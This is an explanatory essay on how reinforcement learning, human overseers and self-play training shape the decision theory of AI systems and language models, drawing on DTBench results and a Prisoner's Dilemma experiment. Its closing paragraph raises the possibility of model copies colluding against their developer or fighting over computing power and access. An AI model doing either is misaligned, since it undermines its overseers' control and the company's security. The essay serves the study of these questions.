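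Some learners never settle on a policy. In one version of Death in Damascus, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the learner, and escaping is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy. A common type of learner, called ε-greedy, takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from a small and shrinking amount of exploration. It can't settle because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. A softmax learner varies its odds smoothly with its estimates, so it can reach a mixture. In simulations of a version where the learner should go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found the right odds if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

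Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost certainly never settles. They simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the learner, with a penalty for losing ten times the reward for winning. In this game, ε-greedy learners kept changing their preferred move, at longer and longer intervals. A tester who stopped watching during a long interval could wrongly conclude that such a system had settled.

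These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. If she instead forecasts each act, exploration included, with 90% accuracy, taking one box earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and taking both earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the same learner comes to take one box. In an earlier experiment, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen found that unmodified learners ended up maximising expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the odds. A developer therefore can't tell from the learning method alone whether her system will act like a CDT agent or an EDT agent.

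One possible remedy is to have the learner estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Earlier research found that such learners settle on the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. A realistic system has far too many possible policies to try them all, so it would have to predict the value of those it hasn't tried. Researchers have begun to build such predictors for ordinary problems, but Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical they are.

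Another approach uses learners that prepare for the worst of several possible environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares these learners with classical ones and argues that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

The proofs cover simple learners that estimate the value of acts. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for later work. These methods adjust the probability of each output directly, and developers usually use them to train language models.

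### What the overseer looks at

In these examples the reward comes directly from the environment, but developers often have a person or another program score what the system does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whose decision theory then determines the system's behaviour. His agent acts only to get a high score, and the overseer bases each score on how well she expects the act to serve her own goals.

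Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer scores the agent after counting the money, the score is the amount of money, so her own decision theory makes no difference. A CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and has to score the act alone. If she uses CDT, assume that she thought box B was as likely to be full as empty before she learned what the agent did:

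| Overseer's theory | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The agent's act causes its score, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent both choose whichever act the overseer scores higher. In this case, the overseer's decision theory determines which act the agent chooses.

If an overseer who believes in CDT gives accurate scores, the agent will take one box, which she considers irrational. She agrees that box B is probably empty once the agent has taken both boxes, and an accurate estimate of the agent's winnings would reflect that. To get the agent to take both boxes, she has to score each act as though it revealed nothing about the prediction.

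A developer who wants the overseer's theory to prevail should therefore have the overseer score acts before learning how they turned out. These scores will be less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer has to consider both the act and its results, Oesterheld says the developer needs to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's.

Developers train language models in both ways. A person who rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it judges only the act, so her opinions about Newcomblike problems could affect the model without her noticing. A program that rewards a trading agent for its profits bases the reward only on the result. Oesterheld's analysis doesn't establish which theory the trading agent would follow, because he assumes that the agent already uses CDT or EDT and has finished forming its beliefs about the world. If other traders know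 the probabilities with which the agent chooses its trades but can't predict individual trades, the results on learning suggest that training would push it towards ratifiable policies, which often means the choices a CDT agent would make.

### Asking language models

Researchers mostly find out what training has produced by asking the models questions. In December 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published DTBench, a dataset of questions about Newcomblike problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the 2026 version as 537 multiple-choice questions, nearly all of them original. Of these, 407 test competence, for instance by asking what CDT or EDT would recommend in a given situation, and a second expert checked every answer. The remaining 130 ask about the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no objectively correct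 answers.

The two kinds of question measure different things, since a philosopher who rejects CDT can still say what it recommends. But *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports, in its summary of the 2024 findings, that models that did better on the competence questions were more likely to take one box. So were models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

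Newer models show the same pattern. In a 2026 comparison, the correlation between competence and rejecting CDT's answers was about 0.8 across all the models. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, but only 0.55 among OpenAI's.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the competence questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. The best models can therefore work out what each theory recommends, but it is harder to find out which one they would act on. A high score also doesn't show that a model could settle decision theory for its makers, because experts already knew the answers to these questions. The paper also tests how well models judge philosophical arguments and how consistent their stated beliefs are, and the best models are still well below the estimated ceiling on both.

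It isn't clear why more capable models give more evidential answers. They might all lean towards EDT equally, with the weaker ones making more mistakes when they apply it. Researchers checked this by pairing attitude questions with competence questions about the same scenario. A model's overall competence still predicted its attitude after the researchers controlled for how well it understood that scenario, so such mistakes don't seem to be the whole explanation. The models may also have picked up the views of people who write about decision theory online, or the people who rate their answers may prefer models that take one box. It may also be that taking one box is correct and better reasoners notice this.

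A model can give answers that DTBench counts as evidential without favouring EDT, because FDT gives the same answers as EDT to most of the questions. When researchers asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

The scores also need to be checked question by question. Leaving aside questions that don't measure attitude cleanly, Cooper counted 17 on which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of these, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer, so the model was departing from all three. One of the 13 resembles the smoking version of the gum case. The model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although smoking is the right choice under both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence.

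The questions she left aside accounted for another 16 answers that didn't fully match EDT's. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant checking a program Alice wrote to train an agent notices that the trained agent will behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The model was asked four times whether the assistant must warn Alice and said no each time, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who thinks CDT is mistaken could also believe that the assistant has no duty to bring it up.

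### How wording and familiarity affect the answers

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 that asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. With $1,001 in place of the $1 million, only the DeepSeek and Kimi models switched to taking both boxes.

With a 99% accurate predictor, the new expected payoffs are:

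One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT and FDT would therefore also recommend taking both boxes, unless the predictor's accuracy was above about 99.95%. Claude still took one box, assuming it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is right only if the predictor is nearly perfect. Grok 4 calculated roughly the payoffs above and also took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* treats this as a sign that Grok's choice is more principled than DeepSeek's, but neither EDT nor FDT supports taking one box with those numbers. Grok could equally have been repeating the well-known answer to the original problem.

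The same models were asked about the smoking case, and all that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi gave its answer with little confidence. The author concludes that together the answers fit FDT best. A few prompts per model are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an EDT agent that can use the tickle defence might also smoke, though it would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer. In another 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes with the standard wording, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. A developer who had tried only one of these prompts would have misjudged how stable the model's choice was.

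New questions make it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but its training data still contains the arguments people use to answer them. A model can also describe a decision theory well without using it to make decisions. Its answers about Newcomb's problem are therefore weak evidence of how it would negotiate with a supplier who had already tested offers on a copy of it.

### Games between copies of one model

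Researchers have tested this more directly by training a language model on games against copies of itself. In 2026 a group used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both copies cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The researchers told the model in its prompts that the other player was a copy with the same instructions.

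Cooperation earns more for the whole group, but the training rewarded defection. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers from the model and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. They then made answers with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect:

Grade for cooperating: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) ÷ 15 = 0.47

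Grade for defecting: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.60

Group average: (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.60) ÷ 16 = 0.75

Defection becomes more likely after this round, as it does whenever a group contains both cooperating and defecting answers, even though a group that always cooperated would average 1 and one that always defected would average 0. Grading each answer against the rest of its group treats the other answers as fixed, much as CDT does.

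The effect also appeared outside the game. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

The change also depended on how the researchers phrased their questions. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 trials. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no in all 20 trials, both before and after training.

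The researchers designed this training to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how strong it would be in the training of commercial models. Ordinary tasks with several agents would probably push less consistently towards CDT, though developers might use far more of them. Later training could also reverse the effect. The experiment does show that a developer can change a model's stated decision theory without mentioning decision theory in the rewards.

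A model that defects against its copy may be using EDT rather than CDT. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same prompt have the same odds of cooperating but can still make different choices. Suppose a model has learned from many tests that it cooperates exactly half the time. Its present choice then gives it no new evidence about what its copy will do. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 for cooperating and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for defecting, so EDT recommends defecting too.

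If the model instead considers every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely, its own choice is some evidence about the copy's. The copy will cooperate with probability two-thirds if the model does, and one-third if it doesn't. Cooperating is worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so EDT still recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating only when the model's choice is stronger evidence about the copy's, for example when the model is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects. To learn which theory a model follows, a tester therefore has to know how random the model's choices are, and what the model believes about that.

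### Why large numbers of copies matter

A developer creates copies of a model whenever she runs it more than once, whereas Newcomb's problem needs an unusual predictor. Oesterheld pointed out in 2019 that successful software normally exists in many copies. He noted that programmers might still fix in advance all the ways the copies interact, but he expected future systems to make more of these decisions themselves.

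With enough copies, even a weak correlation can change which act is best. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share a server that becomes overloaded, and each copy cares only about its own task. An agent that immediately repeats its request gains 1 unit, but every agent loses 0.01 units to delays for each repeated request. A CDT agent treats the other requests as fixed, so it expects to gain 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and repeats its request. If all 1,000 do the same, each ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

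Now let d be the amount by which one agent's repeating its request raises the probability that each of the others does so:

Expected gain from repeating = 0.99 − 999 × 0.01 × d

This is negative once d exceeds about 10 percentage points. An EDT agent that knew this would wait, even though no single agent's request does much harm. An FDT agent would also wait if the correlation came from the agents running the same decision procedure.

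If one agent sends the others a message telling them to take turns and they do, the message has caused their behaviour, and CDT can take that into account. But choices can be correlated without any communication, as when two copies both wait because they reason alike. Copies can also act alike because they received the same order or saw the same warning, in which case their agreement reveals little about how they choose.

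A tester can separate these explanations by closing every channel between the agents, including shared files and notes. She can then keep the payoffs the same, vary only whether an agent's partner is a copy or an unrelated model, and tell the agent which it is. An agent that cooperates equally often with both may just be cooperative in general. If it cooperates more with a copy, it may be taking the correlation into account, but she would also need to rule out a general preference for agents like itself.

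A developer might prefer copies that follow CDT because they could find it harder to collude against her. But these copies might also be more likely to fight over computing power or access, which could weaken her company's security.
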